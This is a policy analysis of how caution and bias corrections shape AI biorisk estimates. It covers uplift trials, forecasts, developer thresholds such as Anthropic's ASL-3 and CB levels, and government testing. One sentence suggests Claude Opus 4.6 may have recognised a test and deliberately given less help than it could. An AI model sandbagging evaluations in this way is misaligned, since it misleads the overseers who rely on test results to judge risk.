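Safeguards can also be counted twice, which makes the estimate too low. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose common minimum thresholds for AI companies. Their formula multiplies the expected harm from a model by a number that depends on how the company releases it: 1 for ordinary public access, lower for access by vetted users only, and possibly higher for published weights. Suppose vetting would cut the expected harm from $60 million a year to $20 million. If evaluators have already measured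 the harm with vetting in place, and a colleague then multiplies their $20 million by one third to account for vetting, the estimate falls to less than $7 million.

Weak elicitation also pushes estimates down. Everyone in the trial had four hours of training in using AI, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Hong and colleagues accept that more proficient novices might have done better. The trial itself offers no simple way to correct for this, because people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. (Heavy users may have been the ones who were struggling.)

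*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests the better approach of varying the likely causes within the trial. Some participants could get more training, extra tools or a specially adapted model. Evaluators could then measure how much each adds instead of guessing.

Measured uplift depends on the comparison group. Suppose 5% of novices succeed with the internet alone, 8% with last year's model and 10% with a new one. The new model's uplift is 2 compared with the internet alone and 1.25 compared with last year's model. Both figures are correct, but treating the 2 as the effect of releasing the new model overstates that effect. OpenAI's threshold, for example, compares a model with the tools available in 2021. If people in the comparison group use AI, the test will tend to understate uplift. Hong and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis without four people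 in the internet group who admitted to occasional AI use. This bias correction didn't change any conclusion.

Ratios of success rates are unstable when few people succeed. Vaccaro and colleagues divide the success rate with AI by the rate without it, and treat an infinite result as a sign that the model has given people an ability they lacked. In a trial of this size, the ratio would be infinite if one person with AI finished and nobody without it did, but about 1 if one person in each group finished. One participant's result could therefore determine whether the model got the highest level of scrutiny.

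### From written answers to laboratory work

Evaluators rely heavily on written tests because they are far cheaper than laboratory trials. One of the best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about problems in virology experiments. According to Anterola and colleagues, leading models score about 52% on it and human experts about 22%. Hong and colleagues chose the models for their trial partly for their high scores on tests like this, but found little improvement in what novices could do.

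Novices may gain less in the laboratory than a model's written test scores suggest, for two reasons. Experts wrote the tests in technical language, and an expert can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, while a novice often can't. Some laboratory skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, may also be easier to learn from a video than from text. An evaluator who assumes that a high written score means equally high laboratory uplift will therefore probably overstate the uplift for novices. If she knows this and uses the score anyway because an overestimate is safer, she has added a margin. If she lowers the estimate using evidence from laboratory trials, she is correcting a bias, even though the model then looks less dangerous.

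Laboratory tasks have the same problem, since nobody can ethically test the harmful task itself. Vaccaro and colleagues propose first checking whether a harmless task predicts performance on similar tasks. They suggest it should explain at least 25% of the variation in results on those tasks. That is a useful minimum, but a task that barely met it would leave three quarters of the variation unexplained, so evaluators would still need a wide range around any estimate based on that task.

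### Three ways to report one result

Someone summarising the trial could truthfully write any of these sentences.

| Sentence | Figure behind it | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| "AI had no significant effect on completing the core tasks." | 5.2% against 6.6% | AI gave no help |
| "AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4." | Average of the pooled estimate | The trial directly measured a 40% increase |
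| "We cannot rule out that AI multiplied success by 2.6." | Top of the 95% interval | A 2.6-fold increase is likely |

"No significant effect" means that the data would not be surprising if AI made no difference, but AI may still have made one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. So few people succeeded that, as they calculated afterwards, a trial like theirs had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An executive who assumes an uplift of exactly 1 because the trial found nothing significant may well be using too low a figure.

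The 1.42 is a central estimate, apparently a mean. The researchers chose the analysis behind it after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than a planned result. But they didn't choose that analysis to be cautious, so the estimate needs no correction for caution.

The figure of 2.62 is the upper bound of a 95% interval, which is normally the 97.5th percentile because the interval leaves out 2.5% at each end. A lognormal curve fits the published figures well and puts the 95th percentile at about 2.4 and the 90th at about 2.1. By coincidence, 2.62 is also the upper bound of the interval for the ratio of 0.79, so two people who quote it could be describing different outcomes.

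Vaccaro and colleagues want evaluators to lean towards caution when they analyse results, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend running trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, which narrows the range of an estimate without adding a safety margin. They also recommend relaxing the usual corrections for testing many hypotheses at once, which does add a margin. Hong and colleagues, for example, tested four tasks separately. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the advantage in growing cells had a P value of 0.025. That is significant on its own, but a strict correction for the four tasks would require a value below 0.0125.

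The executive's threshold for action should already reflect the harm of missing a dangerous model, so evaluators who relax their standard of evidence for the same reason count that harm twice. Vaccaro and colleagues largely avoid this by asking for both corrected and uncorrected P values, along with effect sizes and intervals.

They also say that evaluators should never claim safety just because a result wasn't statistically significant. Evaluators should first decide how much uplift would be worrying, then show that the plausible range lies below that threshold. The interval for completing the core tasks lies entirely below 5, the threshold Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices a fivefold advantage under those conditions, but it can't support the same claim about a twofold advantage.

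### What a year of progress justifies

The trial began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only for the last two weeks. All of them are now more than a year old. Newer models may well help novices more, so an evaluator has good reason to raise the trial's estimate before applying it to a current model. In principle this corrects a bias, but nobody knows how large the correction should be, so the models' age doesn't justify any particular multiplier. It also isn't a reason to ignore the trial, since newer models may not have removed the need for practical skill. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

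As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The closest newer evidence comes from trials of written plans. Anterola and colleagues report that in Anthropic's trials, Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' protocol scores by 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97. Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and had no published confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be chance. The fall could also mean that Opus 4.6 recognised the test and gave less help than it could have.

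The correction could also come from forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to forecast the trial's results. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was a 12% success rate without AI and 27% with it. After the respondents learned the actual figures, their median forecast for the AI group was only 7% in a repeat with 2026 models and 11% in a repeat in 2030.

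These forecasters greatly overestimated uplift in the laboratory, while experts in another of the institute's surveys greatly underestimated progress on written tests. Their forecasts are therefore weak evidence for a correction in either direction. If the 7% is about right and 5% succeed without AI, repeating the trial would require roughly 1,700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial of the original size would probably find "no significant effect" again, even though AI made success about 40% more likely.

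### From uplift to the probability of an epidemic

Policymakers need to know how likely an attack is, which even a precise uplift ratio doesn't measure. In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey that tried to link the two. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, questioned 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. Of the experts, 59% said they knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had doctorates (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*). Respondents estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first as things stood and then under various assumptions about AI.

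| Assumption | Median expert's probability for the year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protection against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA customers and orders | 0.4% |

The survey gives separate estimates of the risk with and without safeguards, which makes it hard to count the safeguards' effect twice. The probabilities are medians of respondents' estimates, with no safety margin deliberately added. Individual respondents may still have been cautious when they chose their numbers.

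Oddly, a good score on a written test worried the median expert slightly more than the prospect of half of all non-experts being able to make a virus. The difference may be noise, since a median from 46 people is imprecise. Respondents may also have taken the score as a sign of other abilities. In either case, the 1.5% figure doesn't show how much the tested ability alone would add to the risk.

The 1.5% figure should not be read as the current risk either. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that o3 had matched the virologists by April 2025, although most respondents had not expected this until after 2030. But when Parry and colleagues later asked their 77 respondents about a similar outbreak in 2028, the median was again 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after seeing the trial's results. The two groups and the exact questions differed, but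 the later answers suggest that people did not raise their estimates fivefold after o3 matched the virologists.

The experts also disagreed very widely, which the median doesn't show. In the later survey, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The error bars in the 2025 survey's charts show how precisely the survey estimates the median, so a reader who took them for the spread of opinion would think the experts agreed much more than they did.

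The quartiles also set a minimum for the average answer in the later survey. If everyone in the top quarter had said exactly 1%, and everyone else had given the lowest figure their quarter allowed, the average would have been about 0.33%. The real average must therefore be higher than the median, possibly by a lot, which matters to a policymaker estimating an expected loss. But the survey counted laboratory accidents as well as attacks, so even its average isn't the probability of an AI-assisted attack.

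Risk doesn't rise in proportion to uplift, either. When respondents imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. They expected a fivefold uplift to roughly double the risk, rather than raise it fivefold to 1.5%.

Another approach calculates the probability from a model of an attack. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates what would happen if AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to synthesise viruses as complex as influenza and also helped them plan an attack. The annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion in damage. An online summary of the report gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, with about 10,000 expected deaths and $120 billion in damage.

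The summary gives a smaller rise in probability but larger damage. Dividing the figures shows that the two versions use different values for each death, about $8 million in one and $12 million in the other, and different death tolls for each epidemic, about 1.4 million in one and 2 million in the other. Comparing only the dollar totals could mislead a reader into thinking that an attack is more likely in the summary's estimate.

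### Asking experts, then simulating

Evaluators have no data on whole attacks, so they have to combine experts' judgments about the stages of an attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a *Delphi study*, in which experts first make estimates separately and then discuss them as a group. The organisers give the experts precisely worded questions and short exercises in judging probabilities, and skilled forecasters challenge their reasoning during the discussion. The method also includes a simulation in which language models play the experts. If all the simulated experts come from one model, they are likely to share its mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people.

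The choice of experts can shift the estimate. Before the laboratory trial, the median virologist expected 40% of the AI group to succeed and the median generalist forecaster expected 16%, but only 5.2% did. Parry and colleagues warn that such differences between small groups are noisy. Still, a panel made up only of virologists could have produced a very high estimate without anyone intending to be cautious.

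Anterola and colleagues describe how a *Monte Carlo simulation* could turn such judgments into a distribution of uplift ratios. The experts estimate the chance of success at each stage of an attack, with and without AI, and give a range for each estimate. A computer draws one value at random from each range and multiplies the values across stages to get the whole attack's chance of success, once with AI and once without. Dividing the first by the second gives one simulated uplift ratio. The computer repeats this many times, perhaps 10,000, to produce the distribution.

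The simulation handles uncertainty better than multiplying single figures does. Applying the trial's upper bound of 2.62 for a typical task to three tasks in a row would give an uplift of 18. Hong and colleagues' statistical model put the upper bound for the actual core sequence at 2.35.

Even so, the structure of the simulation can lower its estimates. If a stage has three independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, an attacker who tries all of them has a 27% chance of getting through. A model that includes only one route gives 10%. Anterola and colleagues therefore let some stages have alternative routes, although they acknowledge that experts disagree about how many exist.

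They propose that stronger safeguards should apply when the 90th percentile of the simulated uplift exceeds a level fixed in advance, for example 2. A company would then act once there was more than a 10% chance that AI had at least doubled an attacker's chance of success. The uplift would have to come mainly from the practical stages of an attack, because models already do so well on written questions that further gains there would change little. This requirement corrects a bias by keeping written scores from inflating the result. Using the 90th percentile adds a visible safety margin.

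Nobody has yet collected the expert estimates that this rule needs, and Anterola and colleagues call it a target specification, not a rule that anyone could use today. Results from the laboratory trial give a rough idea of how it would work. Under the lognormal approximation, the 90th percentile of uplift is about 2.1 for a typical task, so the rule would apply, but about 1.9 for the whole core sequence, so it would not. An executive who heard only that a model had crossed the threshold might think it had doubled people's success, when the central estimate for a typical task was an increase of about 40%.

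Experts could also duplicate the margin before the simulation begins by raising their estimates out of caution. If they had raised every estimate for the core sequence by just 6%, its 90th percentile would have passed 2. The organisers can discourage this by telling the experts that the rule already uses the 90th percentile and asking for best guesses with honest ranges. Nobody could detect the extra caution later by comparing the model with real events because, as Anterola and colleagues point out, sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there are no outcomes to check it against.

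Evaluators who disclose their caution also need to say whether it raises or lowers their figures. In their model of cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues ignore the help that AI gives to defenders, which they call conservative and which raises the estimated harm. They also call it conservative to assume that AI increases attacks only by some fraction of the existing number, but this lowers the estimate, since autonomous systems might launch far more. Their proposed biological threshold concerns attacks with mass casualties, while California's law covers incidents that kill more than 50 people. They describe the threshold as "a conservative complement" to the law, although it would be reached later than the law's. A reader who knew only that these figures were conservative couldn't tell whether the true risk was likely to be higher or lower.

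## Caution in AI developers' thresholds and release decisions

The company that builds an AI model usually also tests it, sets the ability level at which it will add stronger safeguards, and decides when to release it. It reports most of this in one document, a *system card*, published with the model. A statement such as "we cannot rule out that the model crosses our threshold" is often both an estimate of what the model can do and the reason for a decision about its release, and readers may take it as either.

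Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published unusually detailed cards. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and listed only Anthropic as having run a controlled trial with people. In Anthropic's cards, caution appears in the model's score, the threshold, the gap the company wants between the two, and its rule for doubtful cases.

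### The ASL-3 decision for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Until then the company had released every model under ASL-2, which included training the model to refuse dangerous requests. According to Anthropic's system card, a model reaches the ASL-3 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

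Anthropic distinguished between rule-out and rule-in tests. A model that does badly on a rule-out test presumably lacks the dangerous ability. A rule-in test is harder, and a model that does well on it presumably has the ability. Some tests had one cut-off for ruling the ability out and another for ruling it in.

| Test | Cut-off | Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Trial of people planning a biological weapon | Uplift of 2.8 or less is acceptable; 5 or more is a significant added risk | 2.53 |
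| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the danger out; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1%, the experts' average | Above the cut-off, like an older Claude model |
| Questions about biological weapons | As good as experts or better on 27 of 33 | Better on 17 of 33 |
| Four sets of questions on laboratory biology | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

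The results were mixed. Biosecurity specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte also questioned the model over three days. They reported substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but the model still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

In the planning trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan. People with only the internet scored 25% ± 13% on average, and people who also had Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%. Every plan contained critical failures. The uplift of 2.53 was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it "sufficiently close" that the company could not rule out the danger.

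Chance alone could justify Anthropic's decision not to rule out the danger. If each group had nine members and the ± figures are standard deviations, the 95% interval for the uplift runs from about 1.8 to 3.6, and there is roughly a 30% chance that the true value is above 2.8. On the same assumptions, the interval for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model in the same release with an uplift of 1.70, would end at about 2.5. Anthropic did rule out the danger for Sonnet 4. A rule that the whole interval must lie below 2.8 would have produced both decisions, but Anthropic did not state a rule, so readers can't tell how far below 2.8 an estimate must be for Anthropic to rule out the danger.

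The threshold of 2.8 already included some caution. Anthropic acknowledged that a written plan is a much weaker guide to real attacks, which also require materials, persistence and practical skill, but it used a similar threshold for the written trial "to be conservative". Someone who does 2.8 times better on paper probably gains less in a laboratory, where Hong and colleagues later found little benefit for novices. The threshold is therefore stricter than it looks, though nobody outside the company can calculate by how much.

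In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) noticed a problem with the upper cut-off of fivefold uplift. The internet group scored 25%, so reaching the cut-off would require a score of 125%. If scores stop at 100%, the highest uplift this trial could have shown is fourfold, so its results could rule out the danger or leave it uncertain, but could not confirm it.

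Anthropic also tested the model cautiously. It used versions without safeguards where it could, and on the virology tasks it counted the best of five attempts. A model that succeeds on 22.5% of single attempts will succeed at least once in five about 72% of the time, but an attacker benefits from the extra attempts only if they can tell which one worked. For this reason, Anthropic relied on the average score in a different test, on creative biology, where an attacker couldn't check the answers. Opus 4's average score on that test was 0.45, and its best score in 30 attempts was 0.81.

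### Acting without an answer

According to *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic's policy requires stronger safeguards if a model reaches a threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. The policy also lets the company use a higher standard without being sure it is needed.

Anthropic chose the safeguards for Opus 4 before it had the results. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company decided to protect its next most advanced model whether or not it had shown that this was necessary. It wanted to be ready before the safeguards were essential, and it expected to need practice in improving them. These are good management reasons, but they are not evidence about Opus 4. Because Anthropic acted partly for these reasons, the activation alone does not show that the model was dangerous.

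The safeguards included filters that checked requests and answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic admitted that the filters would sometimes block legitimate requests, and it exempted some vetted users from them. It also monitored for misuse and paid people to report ways around the filters. It used more than 100 security controls to keep outsiders from stealing the model's weights, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems.

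Anthropic called the measure provisional and said it might remove the safeguards if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold. It was still using ASL-3 when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Each new model is generally more capable than the last, so safeguards that are required until someone rules out the danger tend to become permanent.

The kinds of caution in the Opus 4 decision do not obviously count the same uncertainty twice. The strict threshold allows for the difference between written plans and real attacks, and the gap below 2.8 allows for the small sample. But an outsider can see this only by working through the system card. A regulator who knew only that Opus 4 was "an ASL-3 model" might add another margin for both uncertainties.

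### Whether the tests supported the decision

Ho and Berg reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies. They thought a low score on a written test was good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score was hard to interpret because written tests leave out much of what makes real work difficult. The companies' tests hardly addressed sceptics' objections that attackers need hands-on skill and a well-equipped laboratory. Many tests were also secret. Some secrecy keeps dangerous information out of circulation, but Ho and Berg doubted that this could explain everything the companies left out, such as the range of possible scores in the planning trial.

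Ho and Berg also disagreed with Anthropic about the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic had set the test aside as saturated, meaning too easy to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, because even an older model beat the experts. Ho and Berg replied that the best score at the time was only 43.8%. Later results support them: Claude Opus 5 scored 59% in July 2026. A test can keep measuring progress long after models pass the human average, although higher scores don't show how much more the models would help an attacker.

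Ho and Berg concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that language models could help amateurs make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3, because the tests made the danger plausible and nobody could rule it out. These conclusions are compatible because weak evidence calls for a wide range of risk estimates, and safeguards can be worthwhile if the top of that range is bad enough.

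That September, Anthropic defended its decision without directly answering Epoch AI. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) concedes that written trials are imperfect but argues that they show AI could plausibly help a malicious amateur more than the internet does. It also describes a 2024 laboratory trial in which eight people carried out basic tasks. Those with Claude did no better than the rest, but everyone did surprisingly well, so Anthropic suggested that hands-on skill might matter less than many people thought.

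Results from eight people doing basic tasks are weak evidence for this. In the much larger trial by Hong and colleagues, only about 6% of the novices completed the core tasks. The evidence so far supports the sceptics' objection more than Anthropic's reply, at least for models from mid-2025. That doesn't make the decision wrong, because Anthropic had to make it before the larger trial's results were available and could reverse it later.

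### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In July 2025 OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user, as having "High" biological and chemical capability, and switched on the matching safeguards. OpenAI described this as a precaution, saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

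The caution is clearest in OpenAI's rule for doubtful cases. A month earlier, Ho and Berg had found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not give clear cut-offs for their individual tests, so readers can't tell how far a score is from the cut-off. If OpenAI's testers had rounded up an ambiguous result and its executives had then applied the precautionary rule, nobody outside the company could have known.

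OpenAI's definition of "High" may also contain caution. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, lists the thresholds of six companies as of May 2025. OpenAI compared a model with the tools available in 2021 and Anthropic with those available in 2023, while Amazon and Meta used current tools. The Forum points out that a fixed year keeps developers from shifting the baseline. If each model is compared only with the one before, a series of small increases can add up to a large one unnoticed. But an old baseline overstates what a single new release adds, so an executive also needs a comparison with current tools.

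All six companies also used a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" to describe the uplift that matters, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers have to judge for themselves what such words mean. A cautious company can set a lower bar than a relaxed one while using the same word, so two companies that report a model "below the threshold" may be reporting quite different levels of risk.

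Google DeepMind built some of its caution into an *alert threshold* set below the level of ability it considered dangerous. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company used this threshold in early-warning tests to flag models that might reach the dangerous level before the next round.

Suppose a score of 80 on a test means a model is dangerous, and scores usually rise by 10 points between rounds of testing. A company that sets its alert at 70 is only allowing for expected progress. An alert at 60 adds a safety margin of 10 points, in case progress is faster or the test misses something. If the company announces only that a model has reached the alert threshold, outsiders may think its score is 80. If they know about the 20-point gap but assume it is all safety margin, they may wrongly conclude they have plenty of time.

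### Known weapons and novel weapons

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 defines separate thresholds for two kinds of chemical and biological threat. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then use, known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop and use a novel weapon.

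Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it did not cross the CB-2 threshold. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic also introduced protections against help with novel weapons, reflecting a concern that its official finding of "not crossed" did not convey.

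The finding also depended on how Anthropic worded the threshold. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic's higher threshold in 2025 covered substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes, including help that sped up their existing work. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objected that version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy no longer tested whether a model significantly helps attackers, but whether it can stand in for world-leading specialists. He thought this made the threshold strictly harder to reach and Anthropic was wrong to call the change a clarification. Under the broader wording he describes, Mythos 5 might have crossed the threshold on Anthropic's own assessment.

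A narrower definition may still be better if a lack of top specialists is what prevents novel attacks. But raising a threshold removes some of the protection it gave, just as lowering one adds a safety margin. A policymaker comparing "not crossed" in 2025 with "not crossed" in 2026 needs to know that the threshold's definition changed.

For Opus 5, released on 24 July 2026, Anthropic ran only automated tests. It skipped trials with human participants and questioning by experts because it judged that the model did not go beyond Mythos 5. It tested several versions of the model, including one without safeguards, and reported the highest score. Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872 on the two long virology tasks. Anthropic now treated a score above 0.80 as a "notable capability", although for Opus 4 it had used the same figure as the cut-off for concluding that the danger was present.

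Anthropic said it was hard to be fully confident whether Opus 5 had CB-1 capabilities. It noted that Opus 5 was more capable than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which it had "conservatively treated" as having them. This comparison justifies giving Opus 5 at least the same protection, but it is weak evidence that Opus 5 has the capabilities. Any caution in the decision about Sonnet 4.6 carries over to Opus 5, and it could carry over again if a later system card makes a similar comparison. Readers may eventually mistake the precaution for a finding that the models have these capabilities.

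Anthropic applied filters, vetted exemptions, rewards for reporting weaknesses and protection against theft of the weights. It thought these made the risk of a catastrophe with known weapons low but "still not negligible". Anthropic also explained that whether a model has crossed the threshold matters less when safeguards are already in place, so the company may discuss the question in less detail. This is a sensible way to spend testers' time, but the decision to apply safeguards can then reduce the evidence in the next risk assessment, so anyone who later considers removing them will have less evidence to consult.

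For CB-2, Anthropic reasoned in the opposite direction. Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on many of the automated tests, yet Anthropic concluded that it was the weaker model, partly because it wasted time on needless checks. In one exercise, each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target and not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Opus 5 failed in both of its attempts, once submitting 17 unranked designs. Anthropic may be right that automated tests miss such weaknesses, in which case its adjustment corrects a bias. But three runs are little evidence for that, and poor elicitation could also make Opus 5 look weaker than it is.

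*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of the finding for a later model, says Anthropic was probably right that the model does not cross CB-2. But the reviewers were worried that the judgment relied on perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemical weapons. They also estimated that the human participants in one test had 2 to 10 times the resources the model had, which could make the model look weaker than it is. And they found no sign that Anthropic had asked any third party to check its chemical and biological findings.

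Anthropic has continued to treat models as having CB-1 capabilities, and on that basis gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5.

### Warning levels between the thresholds

A threshold that describes a finished weapon is hard to test because testers have only partial evidence. A company needs evidence about the whole process to conclude that a model crosses CB-2, but it can conclude the opposite by pointing to a single step where the model fails. Even testers acting in good faith will therefore tend to report that the model hasn't crossed the threshold.

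One proposal is for developers to keep CB-1 and CB-2 as firm limits and add warning levels between them. These would be based on measurements such as how quickly people finish a harmless project with the model's help or how often an expert has to correct the model. A developer might decide in advance that if a model cuts the number of expert corrections in a protein-design project from 40 to 20, the developer will restrict access to that ability and commission an outside review. It would then have to act on partial evidence and couldn't choose the cut-off after seeing the score.

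According to the Frontier Model Forum, several companies already use tiered warning levels so that they can respond well before a risk becomes intolerable. Adding more levels would make these decisions easier to follow, but it would also create more places where a safety margin could be hidden. For example, testers might round up a result just below a warning level, even though the level was already set low to allow for errors in testing. A developer can prevent this by telling testers how much early warning each level provides and asking them for their best estimate of the score.

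### Precaution as a management decision

Suppose stronger safeguards cost $20 million a year and would prevent an expected $100 million in annual losses if a new model has a dangerous ability, but none if it doesn't. They are worth buying if there is more than a 20% chance that the model has the ability. An executive whose testers put the chance at 30% should buy them, even though the model probably lacks the ability.

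An AI developer could write that its testers estimate the risk at 30% and that it applies its safeguards when the estimate is above 20%, instead of announcing that it "cannot rule out" the danger. A regulator could then disagree with either number, and would know that the estimate contains no safety margin.

Anthropic called its decision to apply ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 precautionary, and its executive Jared Kaplan told TIME (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*) that the company was not certain the model posed severe risks. Even so, a reader discussing *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was confused about how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that the company treated as if it had. Both get the same safeguards, but their estimated risks can be very different.

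Stronger safeguards cost money, turn away some legitimate users and can delay a release. Ho and Berg point out that developers therefore have an incentive to understate dangerous abilities or to test for them too little. They suggest placing more trust in tests by outside bodies.

Companies also have motives to overstate the danger. Warning that a model might help people make weapons advertises how capable it is. A company may also want to look responsible, avoid blame after an attack, or encourage rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. These motives don't show that a particular finding is wrong, and an outsider who adjusts every company's estimate to allow for its motives is guessing.

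How strongly these motives influence a developer probably depends on what a finding would require it to do. A developer that already has filters for known weapons loses little by treating its next model as CB-1. If crossing CB-2 would require expensive new protections or a delay, the developer has more to gain from a finding of "not crossed". Outside checks would therefore be most useful for CB-2, where Anthropic found the judgment on Mythos 5 much less clear.

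## Caution added by AI safety institutes, regulators and legislators

Outside checks on AI developers come mostly from governments. Government institutes test models themselves, while regulators and legislators write rules about how companies must test models and decide whether to release them. Any of these bodies can add more caution to a figure that a company has already raised.

### What government testers publish

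The UK's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 advanced models since November 2023. At first the results went mainly to other parts of government and to AI companies. The public first got an overview in December 2025, when the institute published selected aggregate results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) promises a clear picture of what leading models "can and cannot currently do". It is harder to show what models cannot do than what they can, because a model that fails a test might have passed with better prompts or tools.

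Most of the biological figures compare models with people. On open-ended chemistry and biology questions, models first matched the institute's experts in 2024 and later beat them by up to 60%. That is the largest lead, so the usual lead was probably smaller.

The institute also measured uplift. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable laboratory plan for recreating a virus as non-experts with only the internet. Hong and colleagues' trial found no significant effect of AI on whether novices completed the core laboratory tasks. The results are compatible, since writing a workable plan is different from carrying it out. Transformer also quotes the institute's finding that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with an AI model. In Hong and colleagues' trial,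 a few novices with AI succeeded at such tasks, but so did a few without it.

These figures don't give the probability of an attack or determine whether a company should release a model. A policymaker can't simply multiply her earlier estimate of that probability by five, because risk doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to uplift. The published figures also have no declared safety margin. The institute's private advice to ministers and companies may include one, but outsiders can't tell.

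The American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In late 2024 it published joint reports with the UK institute on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The reports compared each model's biology scores with those of other models but didn't declare either model safe or unsafe. Both institutes called the findings preliminary because their time and resources were limited. A short test is more likely to miss an ability than to falsely detect one, so these limits are a reason to suspect that the scores were too low, but they don't show by how much.

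### Companies that could not rule out help to novices

Few legislators will read every company's system cards, and many will rely instead on a summary such as the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February. According to its key points on biological risk, major developers added stronger safeguards to some recent models because they could not rule out that the models would "meaningfully assist novices" who wanted to make biological weapons.

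The fuller discussion that follows drops the word "meaningfully". Almost any chatbot gives a novice some help, even if it only saves her an afternoon of searching, so no company could rule that out. Whether the help is meaningful depends on the threshold the company sets. The press release, published by AAP as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), keeps "meaningfully" but attributes the failure to rule out the danger to the testing. But tests only produce scores, and the company decides how low a score must be to rule out the danger. That decision may include caution.

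The summary also combines three different decisions. OpenAI acted as a precaution with both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 Thinking. Anthropic also acted as a precaution, but it had defined its threshold differently. Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think because the model had triggered its early-warning alert. A legislator who has read only the summary may think all three companies had the same doubt about the same level of risk. If he then proposes stricter safeguards because companies "cannot rule out" the danger, he may be allowing for an uncertainty that the companies have already acted on.

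The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not adjust the companies' findings up or down, and considers it "unclear whether these evaluations under- or overestimate risk". Tests usually examine one AI tool at a time, although an attacker could combine several. On the other hand, some experts think novices would still struggle to get equipment and regulated materials. Many researchers use harmless substitute tasks because they fear breaking weapons treaties or national security laws. Much of the relevant data is also classified.

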